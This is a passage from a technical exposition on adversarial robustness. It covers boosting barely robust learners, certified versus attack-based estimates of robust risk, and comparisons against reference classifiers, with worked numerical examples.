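$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{\beta} + (1-\beta)^t.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.005$, thirty rounds bring it down to 0.092.

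A single classifier from such a learner may have a robust risk of about 0.9, far worse than a constant classifier on balanced labels. Such a classifier can still be a useful component, because the learner must also succeed on the hard data left over in each round. An edge on one distribution does not guarantee this. For the two normal clouds at radius 0.9, thresholds have an edge of 0.079, which no method can increase because the adversarial Bayes risk is 0.421.

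The doubled radius is necessary when $\beta$ is at most 1/2. Blum and colleagues construct a class in which a learner that guesses the labels of the contested points makes no ordinary errors and is robust to the original adversary on half of the data on average. No learner can guarantee a robust risk below 1/2 for that class. If $\beta$ is above 1/2 and ordinary errors are rare enough, the robust risk is below 1/2, so standard boosting works at the original radius.

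Conversely, a strongly robust learner at radius $r$ yields a barely robust one at $2r$, with $\beta$ close to 1/2, so the two kinds of learnability coincide in the realizable case. A larger $\beta$ is not always possible. For example, two inputs with opposite labels at distance $3r$ allow perfect robustness at $r$, but their balls of radius $2r$ overlap, so an accurate classifier can be constant on only one of them. Blum and colleagues leave open the agnostic case and whether adversarial training of neural networks keeps making progress on the remaining hard inputs.

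Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, keep the original radius and place a condition on the learner's performance on the training sample. In the condition's simpler form, the learner must achieve a robust loss of at most $(1-\gamma)/2$ under every reweighting of the training examples, regardless of the number of classes. Some weighted vote of its classifiers then has no robust errors on the sample. A single conflict makes this condition impossible to meet, because every classifier has a robust loss of at least $1/2$ when each of the two conflicting examples has weight one half. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) gives a milder condition and proves that no boosting method can guarantee perfect robust accuracy on the training set under any weaker condition.

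### Checking the edge on data

Showing that the edge is positive requires an upper bound on the baseline, which any member of $H$ can supply. The bound has to come from a certified error, which counts every example without a proof of robustness as an error. Researchers obtain these proofs, called certificates, by methods such as linear programming, or adding Gaussian noise to the input and taking a vote among the resulting predictions.

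Suppose a classifier in $H$ has a certified robust error of 0.46 on 10,000 test points with balanced labels, and nobody used those points to train or choose it. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence its robust risk is at most

$$0.46 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.472.$$

The trivial loss is 0.5, so the edge is at least 0.028. If someone picked the classifier as the best of 100 on the same test points, the bound rises to 0.480, which is still low enough. A certified error of 0.49 would need about 15,000 test points. (Certificates based on random noise have a small failure probability of their own, which has to be added.)

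An attack that succeeds on 46% of the same points does not prove this, because it gives only a lower bound on the robust error. Suppose a classifier outputs the first of 100 bits, the adversary may flip one bit, and the attack tries ten bits at random. The attack succeeds on 10% of the strings, but the robust risk is 1. Abernethy and colleagues recall that many published defences looked robust only because they hid the gradients that attacks rely on, and that better-designed attacks broke them.

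A conflict matching can give evidence that the edge is small. If a matching forces every classifier to have a loss of at least 0.44 on the 10,000 points, then the best classifier for the distribution also has at least that loss on them. Since that classifier does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and with 95% confidence the adversarial Bayes risk is at least 0.428. The edge of any class is then at most 0.072. The matching does not have to be the largest one. A small matching on a sample is no evidence of a large edge, because samples miss most conflicts.

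| Measurement | What it bounds | Conclusion in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Certified error of a member of $H$, 0.46 | baseline, from above | edge at least 0.028 |
| Attack error of a member of $H$, 0.46 | that member's robust risk, from below | none about the edge |
| Loss forced by a matching, 0.44 | adversarial Bayes risk, from below | edge at most 0.072 |

For the rare disease, the same calculation is too coarse to show that classifier A beats the trivial loss of 0.01, because A's robust risk of 0.007 plus the margin of 0.012 is 0.019. Testing the two error rates separately works better. If all of A's counts are certified, it misses at most 52% of abnormal images and raises false alarms on at most 1.5% of normal ones, each with 95% confidence. These two bounds sum to 0.54, well below the sum of 1 for a constant classifier.

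Real certified results can pass the test. The certified loss of about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 is so far below the baseline loss of 0.9 that 500 test images would be enough. But a test set comes from one distribution, so the check does not cover the other distributions in the family.

### Beating more than a constant

Beating a constant is a low bar, and someone who wants to use the classifier will usually have a better alternative. The definition easily accommodates this. Let $G$ be a set of reference predictors and replace the first condition by

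$$\inf_{g \in G} R_U(g; D) - \inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D) \geq \gamma.$$

By the same argument as before, a learner with $\varepsilon < \gamma$ then beats every member of $G$.

Constant classifiers are still a natural starting point. Suppose the adversary may leave any input unchanged. Then a classifier loses nothing to the adversary, whatever the data, exactly when it gives a single label to each perturbation set. Such a classifier must give the same label to any two inputs whose perturbation sets overlap, and hence to any two inputs connected by a chain of overlaps. If the perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius in $\mathbb{R}^d$, chains connect all inputs, so only constant classifiers have this property.

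If the adversary cannot alter some of the features, there are more classifiers of this kind, and they make a better reference. For example, an attacker may be able to change a patient's scan but not the recorded age. Suppose half of the patients have the disease and a rule based on age alone has an error of 0.35. An image classifier with a robust risk of 0.40 beats the constant classifiers, which have an error of 0.50, but the hospital would do better to use the age rule.

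When the adversary can affect the reference, the new classifier still needs a certificate, but the comparison also needs a lower bound on the reference's robust risk, which an attack provides. For example, if an older network fails on 55% of 10,000 test points under attack, its robust risk is at least 0.538 with 95% confidence. A new classifier with a certified error of 0.46 is then demonstrably more robust.

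A stronger reference also leaves a smaller edge $\gamma$, and the sample size grows as $1/\gamma^2$. If $G$ contains $H$, the edge cannot be positive on any distribution.
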